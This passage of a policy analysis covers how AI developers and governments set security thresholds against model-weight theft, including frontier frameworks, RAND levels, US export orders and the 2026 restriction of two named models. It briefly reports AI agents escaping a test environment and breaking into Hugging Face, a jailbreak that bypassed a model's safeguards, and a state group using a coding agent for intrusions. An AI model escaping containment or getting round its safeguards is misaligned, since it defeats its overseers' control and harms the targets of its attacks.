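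A rule that ties security to capability works only if tests give developers enough warning to improve security. Google sets "alert thresholds", which should show when a model may reach the capability level that requires stronger security before its next full assessment. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. If better methods multiply that power by three each year and bigger training runs by five, a sixfold increase takes about eight months. If Aschenbrenner is right that security against states takes years to build, eight months would have been too short. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

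### The current rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

For models that can help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1), Anthropic plans to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It designed the security part of ASL-3 to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it planned in 2024: staff need a colleague's approval to reach the weights, their access is temporary, and the security team plants fake weight files to catch intruders.

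For models that could replace world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons (CB-2), Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, but it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends about the same level for models that automate AI research. For those models, Anthropic itself plans to run experimental projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and to keep logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It had started the projects by April 2026.

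Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly explained much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning two years of progress in one. If chips and methods together normally improve ninefold a year, they would improve 81-fold a year at the doubled pace.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows RAND most closely, though it adopts the goals of RAND's security levels and not necessarily RAND's list of measures. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, recommends a security level for each threshold. For weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, the level is "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include a dedicated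 insider-risk team, background checks and simulated attacks by advanced hackers.

In recommending security levels, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from help with weapons probably could not steal the weights. It accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost.

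OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for a model that reaches Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, explains that High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement triggers security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

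OpenAI is revising these rules. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The fullest later account of its practice, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release.

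| Developer and threshold | Protection | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Company plan: ASL-3. For the industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals, small teams and other non-state attackers |
| Anthropic: replacing experts in novel weapons | Company plan: ASL-3 protections for more uses. For the industry: roughly SL4 | For the industry: well-resourced groups, up to the strongest plausible attackers |
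| Anthropic: automated AI research | Company plan: experimental security projects and full logs. For the industry: roughly SL4 | For the industry: any group, including those that leading states back, and malicious insiders |
| Google: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | SL2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Google: substantial acceleration of AI progress | SL3 | On RAND's scale, crime syndicates and insiders |
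| Google: full automation of AI research teams | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | On RAND's scale, standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| OpenAI: High ability in biology and chemistry, cyber or self-improvement | Security controls | Not named |
| OpenAI: Critical ability | Safeguards during development too; details unspecified in 2025 | Not named |

### Protection against states

None of the three companies promises to prevent a leading state from stealing its weights. Anthropic and Google recommend SL4 for automated AI research, and Anthropic also recommends it for novel weapons, but both make these recommendations for the whole industry.

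Even SL4 might not be enough, because a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for any state that knew about it. Anthropic suggests SL4 against attackers that include groups backed by top-tier states, but RAND did not expect SL4 to stop those states' most determined efforts.

Cyber ability is the leading criterion in government arguments, but it does not trigger protection against state attackers at any of the three companies. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Still, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release partly because tests had shown a leap in offensive cyber ability.

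Google's reason for stopping at SL2+ is plausible for ordinary software flaws, because defenders can use the same models to fix them. It is much weaker for new attacks on encryption, because encryption takes years to replace.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in its September post *Path to Astra*, the measures it described to reporters mostly concerned customers and the model itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that OpenAI said it would limit harmful cyber requests and watch for signs that the model had broken through its safeguards. These measures would do little against a thief who had the weights.

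All three companies also make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. Google says its recommended levels will be of limited use unless the whole field applies them. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The argument for these conditions has some merit, because one developer acting alone does little to stop a state from stealing a model if others are equally capable and less secure. Suppose three developers hold equally capable models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing each one. If the attempts are independent, the state has about a 66% chance of getting at least one. If a single developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the state's chance falls only to about 53%. If all three do so, it falls to about 14%.

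The argument fails when one developer is clearly ahead, because there is no equal model to steal elsewhere. Anthropic's policy addresses this case. If the company has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that automates AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, including the risk from theft. Of the commitments in the three documents, this one comes closest to promising state-level protection, but it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

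### What earlier versions promised

Under Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-3 security should provide some defence against states as well as protect the company from other attackers. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2024, required stronger security, "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards", for a model that could do complex AI research independently.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The current threshold, CB-2, refers instead to any well-resourced team. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called its latest rewording, in May 2026, a clarification rather than a substantive change.

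In May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop any sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that the danger from known weapons arises when many people get an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. But one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

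Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise with the present division between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic explained that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also stopped listing controls for future safety levels because it had found such lists too rigid.

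In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would adapt its security to any model rated High or Critical "to prevent model exfiltration" (weight theft). It also said it would not further develop a model that still rated Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version kept a requirement for safeguards during development but added an allowance for rivals' behaviour.

Google, by contrast, has tightened its security requirements. Google DeepMind (2025) first attached security levels to its capability thresholds in February 2025, and the April 2026 update raised the minimum to SL2+.

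### The December report on SL3

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people, according to the Reuters account in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately commented to the agency.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

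Anthropic's account is the best evidence, because the company had little reason to understate its security. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. The company did not believe that any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also disclosed that the company's after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of it only through an outside tip, then closed it within hours.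 Nobody took weights, and using a model through a key is very different from copying it. Still, since Anthropic did not detect the contractors on its own, it might also miss an intelligence service.

The report moderately improved the commentator thezvi's opinion of Anthropic, because the company had revealed alarming facts it could have kept private. Companies that publish less may have similar problems.

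Even if the Financial Times is right, Anthropic has not necessarily broken its own rules, because ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. Unlike ASL-3, SL3 covers insiders of every kind, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. OpenAI's framework does not specify which attackers its controls must stop, so outsiders cannot use the RAND rating to judge whether the company has complied.

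### Vague thresholds and expensive security

Critics of the frameworks object that most thresholds are qualitative. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" someone with basic training, and Google asks whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating". Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached such a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that concluding Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's AI research threshold had required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

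A threshold can also measure something other than the danger from theft. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would not treat the research threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Suppose progress would fall from 1.25 to 0.8 index points a month without AI, but AI keeps it at 1.25. The threshold would not be crossed, even though the model makes research more than one and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be. By the formula for lasting gain, a rival four months behind and facing the same slowdown would gain 1.8 points from stealing the model. Anthropic wrote the threshold to detect runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but the threshold could leave a valuable model without stronger protection.

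The link between threshold and protection is also loose. Google will accept less than the recommended security level for a model if it judges the security adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same level. By that comparison, SL2 would be acceptable if every company were at SL2. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the April update an improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. This approach can adapt to new attacks, but outsiders can check a list of controls more easily.

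The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* recommends that OpenAI name the attackers it intends to withstand, publish results from simulated attacks, and plan for the option of SL5. These changes would make the rules easier to check without requiring a precise threshold.

Anthropic concedes some of this. It thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. It has also promised an outside review of its risk report if a model crosses the research threshold and the company redacts important parts of the public version.

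The companies' main reply is that they cannot reach state-level protection alone. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, the Anthropic post announcing the rewrite cites RAND, which reached the same judgement in 2024. Rosen agrees that the companies need government support, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

They also argue that strong security slows research. Rosen said that isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting staff access could all have this effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It estimates that its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

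OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, but some would also hinder a thief. By November, it had put up barriers to cut its frontier training clusters off from the internet. That is a step towards the isolated network RAND lists for SL5, though RAND's standard is stricter. OpenAI did this within four months, which suggests that when developers consider the danger urgent, they can achieve at least some of the security they describe as too slow or expensive.

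The argument that AI developers need government help to secure their models is strongest for SL5. It is much less convincing for SL3, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shouldn't need an intelligence agency to defend itself against criminal groups and insiders.

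## How governments have defined the line

Developers can rewrite their own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A government can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, but it first has to decide which models its rules cover. Governments have relied on four measures so far: the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the harm that follows a theft, and the kind of attacker a developer should expect. A theft that counts as an emergency under one measure can fall outside another.

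### Counting operations

Before a training run begins, its developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take, so a rule based on that number can apply before there are any weights to steal.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both a description and a number. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an unofficial copy of the order, describes a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model met this description even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, which suits weight theft because a thief doesn't have to keep them.

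The description was hard to apply, so the order also set a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department chose a better test, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (100 trillion trillion), or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They also had to tell the government who held the weights, how they protected them and how the model had performed in safety tests. The order set no minimum standard of protection. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

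The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, classifying a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" by default if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

DeepSeek's R1 is a good example of what such numbers miss. The company released the model on the day that Trump revoked the Biden order. The usual estimate of training compute is:

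Operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the text (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how the weights should change. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model it used to make R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of 10²⁶, and turning V3 into R1 added comparatively little. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a month after R1, was the company's largest model at the time, and outside estimates put its training above 10²⁶ operations. On the 2024 edition of a mathematics contest for American high-school students, R1 solved about 80% of the problems and GPT-4.5 about 37%.

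A 10²⁶ rule would have covered GPT-4.5 but left out R1, which was much better at mathematics, though worse at recalling facts. DeepSeek had trained R1 to work through problems step by step, which uses more computing power when someone runs the model but not much more during training.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a developer in January 2027 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 using only about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Meanwhile, training runs keep growing, so the threshold covers more and more ordinary products.

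### The export rule on closed weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its "AI diffusion" rule, which extended export controls from chips to model weights. It created a new category in the export regulations, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 close partners.

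The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The exemption follows the logic of marginal risk.

The rule could not have stopped an intrusion, because a thief would not apply for a licence. But it might have reduced the number of places where a thief could find the weights, since developers would have needed permission to copy them to many foreign data centres.

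Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself remove 4E091 from the regulations, because that takes a notice in the Federal Register. The department promised to publish one and, later, a replacement for the rule. When Commerce restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it wrote to the company and did not rely on a compute threshold.

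### Monitoring instead of restricting

Order 14110 also required a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models' abilities and risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access only if the evidence justified it.

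NTIA argued mainly that the government should weigh marginal risk against the benefits to researchers and small companies. A restriction would also be hard to reverse, because developers and their customers would have moved elsewhere.

The study was about deliberate publication, but its reasoning also applies to theft. NTIA treated the best closed models as an early sign of what open models would soon be able to do. A government that monitored the gap between them, as NTIA recommended, would be measuring T in the hazard formula and would know which closed models were most valuable to a thief. But monitoring takes time. If collecting the evidence takes six months and open models are six months behind, they will have caught up by the time the government can decide whether to impose restrictions.

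### A secret test of hacking ability

The Trump administration replaced the number with a test of AI models' cyber abilities. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of these abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.

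The order also created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview prompted Trump's order, and officials disagreed about how far it should go. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that they considered making government approval mandatory, and that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he worried that the order would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

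A capability test solves the R1 problem, because an efficient model gets the same score as an enormous one that hacks equally well. But the choice of test affects the result. In the British and American assessment, Kimi K3 took over the simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also describes Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41, while the most capable closed models averaged 20.

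If the NSA's benchmark resembles the corporate network, a closed model could reach the threshold only months before a downloadable one does. If it resembles the hardest part of ExploitBench, the closed models are far ahead of the downloadable ones. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the scores are a fair guide to the capabilities a thief would get.

The test covers only hacking. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, or double the speed of AI research, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) points out that cheap open-weight models were below the threshold in June. Even if one now scored high enough, a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer it to the NSA.

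The order does even less about theft. Its opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it never mentions model weights, and a designation imposes no security requirements on developers. The only protections it specifies for a covered model apply to the government's own access. These matter because if agencies received the weights instead of using the model on the developer's servers, the weights could be stolen from the government too.

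The order's review period can also miss a model's first days of internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it, so a 30-day review ending at the announcement would have begun after 12 days of internal use. A developer could consult the government earlier, but the order does not require it to.

### After the August deadline

The agencies had 60 days to design the arrangement, and the White House says they met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did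 not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September. It gave them to the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

By early December the government had not publicly designated any model. It may have designated some in secret, since the order does not require an announcement. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

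The government has influenced several releases without any public designation. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at officials' request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites this case and the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier as evidence that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

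The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report carried by the Greek outlet enikos.gr (*Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*). A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. If so, whether a model is at the frontier may already matter more than its benchmark score.

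Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges one good reason for secrecy, which is that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. But she objects that small developers and outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and judging models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments.

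De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise modeled on older export controls. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its own code-breaking methods secret. It could likewise publish a compute or capability level that triggers review and keep the tests classified. This seems the better design, at least for theft, because a developer has to start building stronger security years before it needs it and can't plan for a threshold it can't see.

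Outsiders also have fewer public test results than before. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Congress may add a measure based on research automation, which the cyber benchmark does not cover. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

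### Injury in California and attackers in Europe

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Theft of such a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

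This definition is clear, and it keeps the state from being overwhelmed with reports of minor breaches. But it excludes the most likely theft by a foreign government, in which an intelligence service copies the weights and uses them secretly. It also depends on tracing an injury to a stolen model, which may be impossible if the thief removes any identifying marks. A theft that let a rival catch up by six months would not count, however much the country lost.

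Another part of the law, which comes closer to preventing theft, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by outsiders or their own staff. The emphasis on unreleased models makes sense because stealing one gives a thief the longest head start. The law lets developers decide how strong their security should be.

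The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also reflect what the developer's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later.

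The code is the only one of these official texts that, like RAND's framework, bases security on who is trying to get in. An earlier draft required at least RAND's SL3. The final version lets each developer set its own security goal, though it also lists specific protections, such as encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them. A developer could sign the code without planning for an attack by a leading intelligence service if it could argue that it did not expect one.

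Under the code, a developer should also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been injured. Like the American diffusion rule, the code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is available to download.

### Britain and China

British official texts describe model weights as worth protecting, but mostly as the developer's property. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners published guidelines that list models among a company's valuable assets and warn that attackers may copy them. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which Britain co-hosted with South Korea, companies committed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from outsiders and insiders. Those commitments do not set a threshold at which a theft concerns the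 state.

Britain has moved closer to treating AI testing as a national security matter. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski report the NCSC's March 2026 finding that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. But the most capable models belong to American companies, so Britain could lose access to them without any theft. One example is the White House's request about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not give to the British institute. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries in this position should treat access as part of their cyber defence.

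China's clearest public text on the subject is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024. It warns that attackers could steal a model's parameters, leading to intellectual property infringement and leaked business secrets, which are commercial losses in the terms of this debate. The government does restrict the export of some AI technology, and in 2020 it began requiring an export licence for recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses. However, most leading Chinese developers release the weights of their best models for free, which would be hard to reconcile with treating those weights as state assets.

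Chinese policy may change if a company builds a model clearly ahead of American ones. Public texts are also a limited guide to what intelligence services want. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and got into a few of the targets. Because the group rented the model through ordinary access, a rule that covers only stolen weights would not have applied.

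### Two thefts under five rules

Suppose a developer has two closed models that it has not yet released. It trained Model A with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking. A foreign intelligence service copies it and uses it in secret. The developer trained Model B with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model is the best in the world at hacking. A criminal gang copies it and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The table applies each rule as written to both thefts, including the two rules that are no longer in use.

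| Rule | Model A: secret theft by a state | Model B: theft by a gang, with a death |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Below the number, so no report | The developer would already have reported how it protects the weights |
| ECCN 4E091 (not enforced) | No licence needed for exports | Licence needed for most exports, which the gang would ignore |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not a covered model | Probably a covered model, but with no duty to protect its weights |
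| California's SB 53 | Not a frontier model, and no injury | Report to the state within 15 days |
| EU code, if the developer has signed it and the model comes under the Act | Security goal applies; report within five days of discovery | Same |

Model A is the more serious loss under the advantage test, and only the European code covers it. Even under that code, the developer has to notice the theft before it can report it. The American rules would work best for Model B, whose danger is obvious, but four of the five would do little to stop the gang from stealing it.

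The measures also apply at different times. A compute threshold can require stronger security before training starts, while a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. A rule that depends on injury applies too late to protect the weights. To prevent theft, it would make sense to use compute to decide which models to test, test results to decide how much a theft would matter, and a named attacker to decide how strong the security must be.

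No government has combined these parts in a binding rule, and none of the five rules measures how far a rival state is behind. The two exemptions for models that are worse than downloadable ones come closest, but they cover only models whose lead is already gone. A government that wanted to apply the advantage test would have to decide how many months behind a rival must be for a theft to matter, and then keep measuring the rival's lag. Officials may prefer not to, since publishing the number would show the rival how long a lead the government thinks it can safely lose.

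## The 2026 export order on two named models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models by name, although nobody had stolen their weights. It feared that foreign intelligence services could use the models' hacking abilities through ordinary customer access. The case is still the clearest public example of a government treating a particular model in foreign hands as a national security problem, and its reasoning could also apply to a theft.

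### From release to recall

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, on general sale on 9 June. The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for named exports. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before Anthropic could send either model abroad or give any "foreign person" access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The letter therefore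 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in California as well as customers in Paris. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, or to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity, DW reports. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if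 Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote in his first letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence for this danger.

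*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon.

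Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. According to Anthropic, the bypass consisted mainly of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any bypass. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything.

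Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account. It had also received only verbal evidence, so it may not have known everything that worried officials. But the R Street Institute, a think tank, quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and also thought ordinary defenders would make such requests. The government has published nothing that contradicts her.

The better argument for the government's caution is that Anthropic conceded in its own statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government that believed this might reasonably want the model withdrawn before then, but the same worry applied to GPT-5.5 and every other capable model on sale.

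Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He told a House committee in July that officials had done their own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the government's assessments of frontier models came from CAISI, the department's testing centre.

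### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

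Both provisions concern exports, and a customer who types a question into Fable 5 does not obviously receive one. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the source code or the technology behind it. Companies have relied heavily on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

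Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a customer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. Giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Giving that person object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, does not count as one, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

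Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another route. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology when the model produces them, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their outputs would help someone develop.

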